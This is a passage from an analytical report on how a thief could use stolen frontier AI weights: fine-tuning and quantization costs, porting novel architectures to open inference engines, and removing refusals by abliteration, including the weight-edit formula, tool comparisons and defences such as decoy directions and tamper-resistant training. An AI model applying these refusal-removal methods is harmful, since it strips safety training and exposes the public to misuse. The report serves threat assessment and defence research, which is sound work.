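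That is a 53-fold difference on the same hardware. Training on ten million tokens would take 22 hours at the lower speed and 25 minutes at the higher one. Workshop Labs also claimed a lower cost per token than any commercial training service, though nobody seems to have checked this independently. Software can support a very large model without making it practical to train. Kimi K2 Thinking was public and fairly conventional, and free software for training such models existed, but the team still had to write a good deal of code to make the training practical. A thief with similarly skilled engineers could do the same for a similar model.

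The largest documented example is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, or 5.6 terabytes at sixteen bits. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a twelve-hour LoRA run on 64 Nvidia GB300 chips, or 768 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $5 to $10 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $4,000 to $8,000. The estimate excludes the engineers' pay and the failed runs that came before. This is a small sum for a company or a state, and many individuals could afford it.

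The run raised K3's score on an American mathematics competition from 13 correct answers out of 30 to 23. Some of this improvement may have come from K3 learning to write shorter answers, because LMSYS limited each answer to 4,096 tokens and marked any solution that ran over as wrong. Even so, the change in behaviour shows that the training worked, which was the purpose of the run.

K3 also provides some recent evidence about four-bit weights. The chips held a four-bit copy of the model to write the answers and a sixteen-bit copy for training. LMSYS compared the probabilities that the two copies gave to the same tokens. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical copies, was about 0.002 and did not grow during the run. This suggests that people can train an adapter at sixteen bits and use it on a four-bit model with little mismatch. It does not show how good K3 would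 have been without compression, because Moonshot released the model at four bits.

LMSYS could publish all this on launch day because Moonshot and Nvidia had worked with it beforehand. LMSYS's engineers also had to make choices that the LoRA formula does not settle. For example, K3 has 896 experts in a layer, and they decided to share one of the adapter's two tables among all the experts and give each expert its own version of the other. Fireworks AI's customers don't have to make these choices, because the company has already written the code that handles them. Its *Make Kimi K3 Yours* advertises LoRA training for K3, then available only in a private preview, as "a one-line change". A thief is unlikely to hand a stolen model to a company like this, since its staff could see what they were hosting.

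Some of the software for dividing a huge model among many chips is public. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot trained K2.5 with NVIDIA's open-source program Megatron-LM. LMSYS also used Megatron for K3. A group with a large stolen model could start with this software and would mainly have to add support for whatever was unusual about the model.

### Supported and unsupported architectures

LoRA, GPTQ and AWQ should all work on a stolen model if the libraries already support its architecture, because the code would perform the same calculations on the stolen weights as on released ones. The thief might have to experiment with the rounding or the amount of training, since models in the same family can respond differently. For a popular released model, somebody has usually done these experiments and posted the results.

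If existing tools don't support the model's architecture, a thief can still round the weights or average two versions of the model, but neither is much use alone because nobody can run the resulting files. The mathematics of LoRA and calibrated quantization is also general, but the software for them requires working code for the model's forward pass, which the thief needs anyway to use the model. Once that code exists, adding calibrated quantization is a modest job. LoRA is only somewhat harder, unless the model is so large that training it efficiently becomes a project in itself.

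The forward pass also has to be correct, which can be hard to confirm. While adapting SGLang to K3, LMSYS's engineers recalculated one quantity with a slightly different formula than the rest of the program used. Every output looked correct, but the model's internal state slowly drifted from the correct values. An error like this could spoil a calibration or a training run without causing an obvious failure.

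Workshop Labs could check its version of Kimi K2 Thinking against Moonshot's own service. A thief could try the same with a closed model that is already on the market, although the developer's hidden instructions and filters would make the comparison less reliable. If the developer had not yet released the model, the thief would have no public service to compare with and would have to judge the code by how well the model performed, without knowing how well it should perform.

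## Whether a closed model would run on open software

A thief can use most of the open tools immediately only if somebody has already written code that implements the stolen model's architecture. Otherwise, the thief has to port the tools. Even when a model's architecture was public, developers have reported ports that took two days and others they expected to take months. The time depends on how unusual the model is, which engine and chip the port is for, and whether the model's developer helps.

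### Why an engine needs code for each kind of layer

A weight file holds the tables that a layer uses, but not the calculation that combines them. For example, attention has to take account of how far apart two tokens are. Most recent models do this with RoPE, which rotates some of the numbers by an angle that depends on each token's position and needs no learned table. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released on 15 July 2026, instead learns how much distance should matter. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) explains that each attention layer has an additional table for this. An engine that has code only for RoPE cannot use that table. If it applied RoPE anyway, the model would get the wrong information about word order, and its answers would probably be useless.

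The engine also keeps a cache of its calculations on earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to repeat them for every new one. In ordinary attention the cache grows with each token, while linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has layers of both kinds. vLLM (2025) describes adjusting the engine's memory blocks so that both kinds of layer took up the same amount of physical memory and one memory manager could handle them. Inkling has short convolutions, small calculations that mix each token with the three before it, and these need a record too. vLLM's developers stored it as if it belonged to an attention layer that uses only the last few tokens, because the memory manager could already handle such layers.

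Making the model run fast takes further work. Engines rely on kernels, which are fast routines written for a particular type of chip. At launch, vLLM could run Inkling on Nvidia's chips but not on AMD's, because the model's new treatment of distance needed its own kernel. A large model also has to be divided among several chips. The simplest division would have made every chip repeat the same convolutions, so vLLM's developers split the convolutions among the chips and wrote new communication routines. This cut one step from 40 microseconds to 8 when the engine was handling a single request. A port can produce correct text without such improvements, so a thief with few users might skip them and accept a higher cost per answer.

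### How similar open models have become

Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists 29 models for September to November 2026. Nineteen of them have more than 100 billion weights, and all nineteen are mixtures of experts. An engine that could not divide tokens among experts would be of little use for large models by then, and the main engines had been able to do so for a long time. The nineteen vary more in how they handle attention:

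| Main kind of attention | What the engine keeps for earlier text | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Two lists of numbers per token (keys and values), which several parts of a layer share | 9 |
| Latent or other compressed attention | A compressed version of the keys and values | 6 |
| Hybrid, mostly linear attention or the similar Mamba layers | A fixed-size summary in most layers and a growing cache in the rest | 4 |

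These choices greatly affect memory use. Based on the gallery's figures, a text of about a million tokens would take up roughly 29 gigabytes of cache in Kimi K3, a hybrid, and 376 gigabytes in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which uses grouped-query attention.

Two models in the same row of the table can need different code. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.AI, has 78 layers and runs 28 of them twice, so an engine that runs each layer once would give wrong results even if it had the right code for every layer. Tencent's Hy4 uses similar attention but passes four parallel streams of numbers from layer to layer, while most models pass one. Raschka writes in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that most of the new features of spring 2026 look like small tweaks in his diagrams, but some are quite intricate.

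New components also spread quickly. DeepSeek's sparse attention picks out the most relevant earlier tokens, typically 2,048 of them, and ignores the rest. In the autumn of 2025 it was so unusual that it delayed a port to llama.cpp. By November 2026, Z.AI, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot and Mistral all had models that used some version of it. Short convolutions like Inkling's also appear in a November model from Marin, an open research project. Each time a developer publishes a model with a new component, somebody writes public code for it, and that code would help a thief whose stolen model had the same component. The code would help less if the closed developer had arranged familiar components in an unfamiliar way, as in GLM-5.4's repeated layers.

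### Qwen3-Next and Inkling

Alibaba released Qwen3-Next in September 2025. It has 80 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Within days, users asked for support in llama.cpp. According to Weekly Project News' *Weekly GitHub Report for Llama.cpp* (2025), which covers 8 to 15 September, nobody had yet submitted code. Some users converted the weights to llama.cpp's file format and tried to run them, but the program stalled. Contributors said conversion was not enough because llama.cpp lacked the model's linear attention and the kernels for it. They expected full support to take months of specialised work.

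The history of the eventual change, llama.cpp's *model : Qwen3 Next (#16095)*, shows some of the difficulties. One step is labelled "BROKEN: chunking", another contains a question about whether somebody had transposed a matrix, and a third contains a complaint that one version failed on Windows and the other on a Mac. llama.cpp numbers its requests and code changes in a single sequence, so the numbers can be used to estimate dates. They suggest that a contributor submitted the first version in the second half of September and that llama.cpp's developers were already optimising the finished one by about February 2026. The wait was therefore at most about five months.

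vLLM announced support for the same model on 11 September 2025. Its developers thanked two members of Alibaba's Qwen team, as well as engineers from NVIDIA, IBM and Red Hat. They could also reuse kernels from Flash Linear Attention, a public collection whose maintainers reviewed the new code. llama.cpp's contributors had to write their own kernels, and their program supports a wide range of personal hardware. The difference between the two engines is therefore partly a matter of help from Alibaba and partly a matter of what public code each engine could use.

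Inkling was at least as unusual. Besides its treatment of distance and its short convolutions, it has a new way of choosing experts, in which two always-active experts compete for weight with those the router selects. Yet it ran on vLLM on the day of its release. Thinking Machines and a partner, Colfax Research, had written the difficult attention kernel, so vLLM's developers only had to integrate it. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a similar partnership for SGLang. Hugging Face reported that Transformers and llama.cpp also supported Inkling on the first day. llama.cpp had since gained code for other unusual models, which may have helped, but it could hardly have supported Inkling's new components that quickly unless somebody had prepared the code in advance.

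The work needed to port a model also depends on how much of the necessary code is missing. According to Weekly Project News, in the week of 29 September to 6 October 2025 llama.cpp's contributors were working on DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, the first model with DeepSeek's sparse attention, and found DeepSeek's published kernel code helpful. In the same week, a conversion of GLM 4.6 failed only because one of the model's files had an unexpected name.

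A model can run on new software and still perform worse than it should. One user reported that a small Qwen model read text in images much worse in llama.cpp than in Transformers, a fault that a recent code change fixed. The user noticed it because there was a second implementation to compare with. vLLM's developers also had a reference implementation of Inkling to compare with their own. On most tests, their version scored within three percentage points of the reference, but with inputs of around 878,000 tokens it found a hidden piece of text 71% of the time, against 81% for the reference. The developers attributed the gap to greater variation between runs at extreme lengths and were still working on it.

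### How developers help before release

vLLM's *Collaboration Policy* sets out the arrangement behind such launches. The project recommends that developers make a model work with vLLM before they publish it. If the architecture is new, the developer explains it to vLLM's maintainers, who decide which specialists to involve. The maintainers then set up a private discussion channel and a private copy of vLLM's code, and the two sides work there on features, accuracy and timing. Chip makers and hosting companies can join with the developer's permission. The maintainers promise not to reveal the architecture or the release date. They keep any early copy of the weights on secure servers and delete it on request.

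"Day-0 support" therefore means that people did the work before release, however long it took. According to the policy, engineering difficulties can delay support even when the developer helps. A thief would have to do all of this work after the theft and without the owner's help. The thief could submit code to vLLM like any other contributor, but everyone, including the owner, could then see the design.

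A model that reuses an architecture vLLM already supports needs little help from the engine's maintainers, who work mainly on architectures it does not yet support.

### Adding support in private

A thief does not have to publish anything to use vLLM. Its *plugin system* lets people register a model while keeping the model's code separate from vLLM's. The engine loads the plugin when it starts, then runs the model with its usual methods for queueing requests and managing memory. An Amazon engineer, writing for vLLM (2025), also recommends plugins for changing other parts of the engine, because they avoid having to maintain a separate copy of vLLM. Companies have ordinary reasons to use plugins, such as running their own models that they never intend to release.

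Baidu used a plugin to launch ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview on vLLM in late 2026, according to vLLM's *All Posts*. Raschka's entry for the model's base version describes two kinds of compressed attention, four parallel streams between layers, and two routers that together choose 10 of 512 experts. So plugins can support quite unusual designs. But Baidu's engineers knew the design because their company had created it, and they wrote the announcement jointly with vLLM's team, so the case is weak evidence about how well an outsider could do this alone.

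Plugins can also add support for other chips to vLLM, which began work on this in December 2024 with the developers of Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *How vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin Enabled Two‑Day Adaptation of MiMo Flash V2* reports the shortest time for any of these ports. Baidu's engineers took two days to get a 309-billion-weight Xiaomi model running on Baidu's own Kunlun chip, even though the model's keys and values differ in size, which standard kernels did not support. This is Baidu's account of its own product. The engineers knew the chip well and could start from code for the model in a development version of vLLM. A thief with an equally skilled team and public code for the same architecture might be about as quick.

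A plugin lets a thief keep the architecture code secret, but the thief still has to know what code to write, which is likely to be the harder part if the design is unpublished.

### What outsiders know about closed models

Companies publish very little about the architecture of their leading closed models. OpenAI withheld the architecture, model size and hardware from its technical report on GPT-4, and most later reports on closed models disclose just as little. Google has said that Gemini 1.5 is a mixture of experts, but not how many experts or layers it has. Nobody outside these companies can say with confidence how much of the code in vLLM or Transformers would work with their current models.

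Companies that publish some of their models and keep others closed provide some indirect evidence. In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-2.4T, its first open-weight model in the class of Qwen-Max, its largest line. vLLM (2026) reports that the model, which has 2.4 trillion weights, has the same architecture as the earlier open Qwen 3.5 and ran on vLLM "out of the box". Someone who had stolen it a month before release could have run it on the public version of vLLM with little or no porting, provided they had enough chips. According to Raschka's gallery, Meta's large open model of October 2026 also consists mostly of familiar parts, including grouped-query attention, sliding windows and 256 experts per layer.

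This evidence is limited. Alibaba already had a large family of open models and a good reason to keep one architecture for all of them, while OpenAI and Anthropic have much less reason to keep their designs close to what public software supports. A company can also leave its best ideas out of the models it publishes. Google's open Gemma 4 models include two small versions with features that save memory on phones and similar devices, but we can infer little about Gemini's design from those features. Leading closed models are probably also mixtures of experts with some method of shrinking the cache, because every developer has to pay for memory and computation. But an engine has to perform a model's exact calculation, so knowing the model's general design wouldn't be enough to run it.

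Outsiders know more about the chips that closed models run on. Google trains and runs Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. The weights are only numbers, so they are not tied to the chip that produced them, although their format can suit one chip better than another. Inkling's four-bit version is a mild example. It runs on both Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips and the older H200, but the H200 benefits less from the compression. On Blackwell an engine can do the arithmetic in four bits too, while on the H200 it has to use sixteen bits for part of the calculation.

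Code is much more closely tied to the hardware. Kernels for a TPU do not run on an Nvidia chip, so a thief who had Google's or Anthropic's own code might have to rewrite its kernels. The code would still show exactly what each layer calculates. vLLM, an open engine, supports TPUs through work by Google's engineers, so a thief who could rent TPUs could start from it. Outsiders do not know which number formats the closed developers use for the copies of their models that serve customers, or how far those developers have designed their architectures around their chips.

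### Whether weights are usable without the architecture

*How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a forum discussion, covers the hardest case, an unreleased leading model with no public information about it. The person who asked wondered whether thieves would end up with an inferior imitation. One reply suggested that the weight file would reveal a fair amount about the design and that a model might tolerate some wrong guesses, but that nobody could work out the whole design of a leading model by blind trial and error.

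Another reply estimated that the work could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas had gone into the architecture. At the upper end, the thief would in effect have to repeat the developer's research. The reply offers no calculation, and the range is so wide that it mainly expresses uncertainty. It does cite Google's open model Gemma, which took a fair amount of effort to get working properly even though developers had a paper describing it and an implementation that contained errors.

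Similarly, llama.cpp's contributors expected that supporting Qwen3-Next would take months, even though they had a public description of the model and working code in another engine. Most of them were presumably volunteers with other things to do, so a full-time team would have been faster. But a team that also had to work out the model's design would need extra time, perhaps a lot if the model had several components that no open model uses. For a model like Qwen3.8-2.4T, there would be almost nothing to work out.

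RAND's view that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights is therefore plausible for a conventional model but much more doubtful for a novel one. Nevo may be right that the missing pieces cost little in either case compared with training the model, but the stolen model would lose value while the thief worked on them.

Several participants thought the question was unrealistic because anyone able to steal the weights could very likely steal at least some of the code too. One of them argued that working out the architecture from part of the code would not be too hard. Banerjee likewise assumes that someone who could steal the weights could steal technical secrets in general. This is a reasonable guess, because the machines that serve a model need both the weights and the code. It is less reliable if the thief copies the weights from storage, or is an employee with access to only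 one of them.

A thief with complete, working code could run the model without vLLM. But the developer's code is unlikely to work with open fine-tuning libraries and quantizers without changes, and it may depend on internal services that the thief doesn't have. To use the open tools, the thief would still have to write a compatible implementation, using the stolen code as a guide and checking the results against it. Llama.cpp's contributors were in much the same position with Qwen3-Next.

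## Whether refusal removal carries over from one model to another

Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, so a thief who takes the weights also takes the refusals, but not any safeguards that run outside the weights. The thief could fine-tune the refusals away, but that usually requires a working training program and examples of harmful answers, while abliteration requires neither. Whether abliteration would work on a model that nobody outside the developer has examined depends on how much models resemble each other in the way they produce refusals.

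### One direction in 13 models

The evidence that models are similar in this respect begins with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). While a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads the list and adds to its values. In a large model, each list has thousands of numbers. Researchers call this list the residual stream and often treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, where a concept can correspond to a direction. Arditi and colleagues used the difference between the average list for harmful instructions and the average for harmless ones to look for a direction that controls refusal.

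Removing the direction from a model's activity mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The second result matters because removal could have stopped the refusals simply by damaging the model.

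Both tests worked on 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The developers used different kinds of safety training, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one company's approach.

The removal can be made permanent by editing the weights. Each table W that adds to the residual stream becomes

W' = W − r rᵀ W

where r is the direction, scaled to a length of one, and rᵀ is the same list of numbers written as a row. The term rᵀW measures how much of the table's output lies along r, and the formula subtracts that part.

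A real r has thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Let r be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the original table outputs (3, 1). The amount along r is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (1.56, 2.08), leaves (1.44, −1.08). This has no component along r, because 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. Whatever the input, the edited table's output has no component along r, and the rest of the output is unchanged.

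The formula is the same for every model, but r differs because each model develops its own internal representation during training. A direction found in Llama 3 would be meaningless in a stolen model. The thief would have to run the stolen model to find its refusal direction, which requires the working forward pass discussed earlier.

Arditi and colleagues put the cost of the edit at less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion weights, compared with just under $200 for the fine-tuning that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B. The edit also did little damage. In the largest model from each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and maths changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern misinformation and conspiracy theories, which are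 close to topics that models refuse.

On a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 models complied with 61% to 80% when the researchers left out Meta's default system prompt (instructions that the model reads before the user's message), but with only 4% to 23% when they included it. The edited Qwen models complied with about three-quarters or more either way. A thief can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figures for Llama 2 are the relevant ones.

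Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to larger models or to leading proprietary ones. They were also unsure whether the direction represents refusal itself or a concept such as "harm" or "danger."

### Methods since 2024

Later research has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two of the results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model that has stopped refusing may still represent a request as harmful.

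It does not follow that a thief would have to remove many directions. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites other work in which distinct refusal directions had almost the same effect on a model's behaviour. He sorts the newer methods into four families:

- Refined single-direction methods still delete one direction but try to do less damage to the rest of the model.
- Multi-direction methods delete several directions, in case refusal does not lie along just one.
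- Optimisation-based methods do not look for a direction at all, but adjust the weights until the model's activity on harmful requests resembles its activity on harmless ones.
- Representation-space methods look for the direction in a different mathematical description of the model's activity, though the example that Young tested removes little refusal by its own authors' measurements.

The best-known optimisation-based method is Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA). Free software exists for methods from all four families, so if one method failed, a thief could try another.

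### Four tools on sixteen models

An earlier preprint by the same researcher, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), tested how well free abliteration tools work on models of different designs. It covers four tools and sixteen models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

One tool, Heretic, ran on all sixteen models, including Falcon-Mamba, which uses Mamba layers instead of attention. Another, known as FailSpy after its developer, ran on only five, mainly because it relies on a research library that did not support most of the others. The remaining two tools ran on eleven and nine models, but Young did not try them on every model, so they might have run on more. FailSpy's low count is another example of the porting problem, in which code is missing, and is not evidence about whether the unsupported models produce refusals differently.

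Running on a model is not the same as removing its refusals. Young measured Heretic's results on eight models, using 100 harmful requests for each:

| Model | Requests still refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 54 |

Zephyr is an easy case because its developers had not tried to make it safe. The other figures probably overstate how many refusals survived. Young counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, but some models answer a harmful request and add a warning that contains one of those phrases. In a check on 900 answers, the phrase search classed 72.2% as non-refusals, while a trained classifier classed 95.7% that way.

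The models that kept the most refusals had also changed the most on harmless requests. With only eight models, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that Heretic's poor results did not come from editing too gently. StableLM and Qwen2.5 changed a great deal and still refused about half the requests.

The damage to other abilities varied just as much. Young compared scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, before and after the edit. The largest gain and the largest loss were both on Yi-1.5 9B, which scored 70.9% before the edit. One tool raised its score by 1.5 points, a gain small enough to be noise, while Heretic lowered it by 18.8 points. None of the three tools measured this way changed Mistral 7B's score by more than a point.

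These maths results cover only three models, with a single run of each tool on each model, but they are enough to show that a tool's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another. A thief would have to try several tools and test the results, which takes time but no unusual skill, at least when the tools already support the model.

### Older and newer releases compared

ARA's developer says standard abliteration usually works "quite easily" on older models but is often inadequate for the latest ones. If safety training were steadily becoming harder to remove, a stolen leading model would be about the hardest case. Young tested the claim in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each made up of an older and a newer release from the same family, 9 to 23 months apart.

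He used one program to edit every model with ARA and at least three direction-based methods. Each method had the same number of attempts and the same limit on how far the edited model could drift from the original on harmless requests. He then tested the edited models on 972 harmful prompts that he had not used to make the edits, and used an automatic judge called WildGuard to identify refusals.

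The table shows how the share of prompts refused changed from the older release to the newer one, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Older and newer release | Before any edit | After direction-based removal (average) | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
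| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based removal, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. After ARA, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Some of the increases reflect higher starting rates rather than resistance to editing. In three pairs, the newer model already refused at least 13 points more before editing. The newer Mistral model also refused more than its predecessor before editing, but the two refused at about the same rate afterward.

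The OLMo pair, from the Allen Institute for AI, fits the developer's claim best. The newer model resisted a refined single-direction method, still refusing 65.0% of the prompts after the edit, compared with 3.6% for the older model. It did not resist ARA, which left the newer model refusing 10.8% and the older one 13.3%.

Google's Gemma 4 is a more extreme example. The basic single-direction method did not reduce its refusals, which were at 89.3% before the edit and 90.1% after it, whereas ARA reduced them to 0.6%. But ARA did worse than the refined single-direction method on Qwen3.8, which still refused 40.4% of the prompts after ARA and 14.0% after the refined method.

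Someone who wants a working model needs only one method to succeed. In Young's data, the best method for each of the ten models cut the share of prompts refused from between 56% and 90% to between 0.6% and 26.6%. Gemma 2, from 2024, kept the most refusals on this measure, and no method was best on every model. Picking the best result after the test makes the methods look slightly more effective than they are, but a thief could run similar tests.

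### How far to trust the comparison

Much of the variation between pairs may be chance. The search for a good edit is partly random, and Young ran it only once per method on the eight larger models and twice on the two smaller ones. The second run typically changed the share of prompts refused by about 9 points, and in one case by 25. The 14-point increase that ARA had shown for the small Qwen pair fell to zero in the second run. Once he allowed for variation of this size, only the increase for OLMo with the direction-based method clearly exceeded it, and even that was uncertain under his most cautious assumptions.

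The choice of prompts mattered too. The increase in how much refusal Gemma kept after direction-based removal came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled himself. The newer model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on those requests, but 7 points less on the four public sets of prompts.

The refusal counts depend on automatic judges. Nobody has checked WildGuard against human judgements of edited models, although its results mostly matched those of a second automatic judge. WildGuard and the OLMo models also come from the same developer, which could have biased that comparison. The increase for OLMo was 32 points with the second judge and 37 with WildGuard, so the main result does not depend on which judge is used.

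The fixed search budget probably makes the models look harder to edit than they are. A typical search on one Nvidia H200 chip took 18 minutes for a direction-based method and 81 minutes for ARA, and a determined attacker could spend far longer. However, Young switched off the models' reasoning, the text that some models write before answering. He cites evidence that reasoning can contribute to refusals, so the same edits might work less well with reasoning switched on.

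One author wrote both preprints, and neither includes a model with more than 32 billion weights. They are good evidence that results vary between models, but weaker evidence of exactly how much.

A model's architecture can also weaken an edit without causing an obvious error. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which restores part of the deleted direction. When Young corrected one method for this, refusals fell on all four models. On Gemma 4 they fell by 20 points, but the model's average score on five tests of general ability also fell by 21 points. The rescaling explained little of the gap between the two OLMo releases, which the correction narrowed only from 61 points to 57.

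An abliteration tool might therefore run normally on a stolen model with an unfamiliar architecture and still leave most of the refusals in place. The thief would notice as soon as the model refused something, but might need to understand the architecture well to find out why the tool had failed.

### Much larger models

The largest model in these three studies has 72 billion weights, while DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, or 22 times as many. Results from smaller models do not suggest that size alone is an obstacle. Without the system prompt, Arditi and colleagues' edit made the Qwen models comply with 75% of harmful requests at 7 and 14 billion weights and with 79% at 72 billion. For Llama 2, the rates were 80% at 7 billion, 61% at 13 billion and 63% at 70 billion. Young also cites a test of 24 open models in which vulnerability to abliteration did not depend on size. The best predictors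 were the type of safety training and the architecture.

The larger gap in the evidence is that none of the models in these three studies is a mixture of experts, as most very large models now are. The formula extends easily, since each expert has its own output table and software can apply the same edit to all of them. It is less clear whether refusal would still lie along one direction that all the experts share or would depend on which experts the router picks. A developer's approach to safety training could matter more than either.

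A larger model would make the search more expensive, but perhaps by less than its size suggests. V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights for each token, so each attempt would need only about twice as much arithmetic as on Young's larger models. Most of the extra cost would be for hardware with enough memory to hold V4-Pro, which a thief would need anyway to run the model.

The closest evidence about closed models comes from companies that also release open ones. Google develops both Gemma and Gemini, and ARA removed almost all of Gemma 4's refusals. In an unreviewed post, ARA's developer also reports that ARA beat direction-based removal on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. These results show that a leading company's safety training does not by itself stop abliteration. But Google and OpenAI may train their closed models differently, and might even put less effort into making them resist editing because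 they don't expect outsiders to have the weights.

### Defences inside the weights

A developer worried about theft could also train its closed model to resist abliteration. Outsiders do not know whether any company does this, but researchers have tried several defences on small open models.

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on longer refusals that describe the topic, decline the request and explain why. Ordinary refusals are short and begin with much the same words, which the researchers thought might concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. After abliteration, the ordinary versions of the models refused only 14% to 21% of harmful requests, while the versions trained on longer refusals still refused 91% to 97%.

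Editing the defended models also did more damage. The defended Llama 2 model's share of coherent answers fell from 100% to 89%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 46.4% to 41.8%. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only single-direction removal, and ARA might do better because it does not rely on finding a direction. Olmo 3.1 is a possible parallel, since it resisted direction-based methods but not ARA. Young mentions a study in which more varied refusal openings made single-direction removal less effective on a small OLMo model, but he did not test whether this explains the difference between the larger OLMo models.

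Another defence hides the refusal direction behind a decoy. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) changes a small number of a model's weights so that harmful requests set off a strong but irrelevant signal. An abliteration tool then tends to find and delete the decoy, which leaves the real refusal mechanism mostly intact. Adding the decoy takes about two minutes on one chip, once the developer has chosen the settings.

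On Llama 3 8B, the decoy cut the success rate of standard abliteration from 85% to 1.8%, and that of Heretic from 88.7% to 18%. But an attacker who adapted to the defence succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 58% against the best defence that requires retraining. The decoy therefore works well against someone who runs a standard tool only once, but offers much less protection against an organisation that could steal a leading model.

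Muhamed and colleagues also assumed that the attacker would not fine-tune the model and had no earlier copy without the decoy. Neither assumption is safe in a theft. Someone with access to a developer's storage might find earlier versions of the model, including ones from before any safety training, and a rival laboratory would know how to fine-tune.

Tamper-resistant training aims to stop fine-tuning attacks. TAR, one such method, repeatedly simulates these attacks and trains the model to keep refusing after them. SEAM, another, is designed to arrange the weights so that harmful fine-tuning would ruin the model's general abilities. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used abliteration on the protected models instead of fine-tuning them. This got around SEAM on most harmful requests. TAR held up better but was still far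 from reliable.

Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any one of many edited versions of the model gave a harmful answer, so their figures overstate what a single edit would achieve. Their criticism of the defences is still sound, because a model trained to withstand one kind of attack may have little protection against another, and a thief can choose which to use. The additional training they developed against abliteration made their attacks less successful but did not stop them.

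All these defences leave the model's harmful knowledge in place. The alternative is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the text that the model first learns from. Removing the model's refusals then cannot release what it never learned. Young cites one related result, in which a full set of safety measures during pretraining gave the most protection against abliteration, but the model had only 1.7 billion weights, so this is weak evidence for much larger models.

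Even if filtering works as intended, a thief could fine-tune the model on the missing material or include it in a request, and a very capable model might work some of it out from ordinary science. But the thief would have to know what was missing and obtain it, which is harder than running an abliteration tool. Filtering is the only one of these defences that does not depend on the model refusing requests.

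### Compliance and competence

An edited model that agrees to a request may still be unable to carry it out, because abliteration does not add knowledge or skill. Most of the tests above measure refusals, so they can make an edit look more useful to an attacker than it is.

Young cites two studies that measured both how often edited models complied and how well they did the tasks. In one, removing a single direction raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but the model's score on a set of security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In the other, edited coding models agreed to insert security flaws into programs, but their size limited how often they succeeded. Young's own results show a smaller gap between compliance and harmful output. Another automatic judge classed about three-quarters of the non-refusals from his larger edited models as harmful. The rest were presumably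 evasive, harmless or too poor to be useful.

An edit can also make a model less competent, as it did with Yi-1.5 9B's maths, but it doesn't always. Across the 42 edited models in Young's main comparison, the average score on five ability tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. A thief who kept testing could probably find an edit that removed most of the refusals with only a modest loss of ability.

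The distinction matters more for a stolen leading model than for the small models in these studies. Removing the refusals from a small open model gives an attacker a willing but not very capable assistant. The same edit to a leading model would give the attacker an assistant that knows and can do much more. Abliteration could therefore leave more refusals in the stolen model than in a small one and still be more useful to the thief.

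The thief might find it hard to tell how well refusal removal had worked. Counting refusals is easy, and ordinary tests show whether the model can still do maths or write programs. But on topics the original model refused, the thief would have no earlier answers to compare with the new ones. A thief who lacked expertise in those topics might not notice that the model's confident answers were wrong.

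## Which of a closed model's safeguards a thief would face

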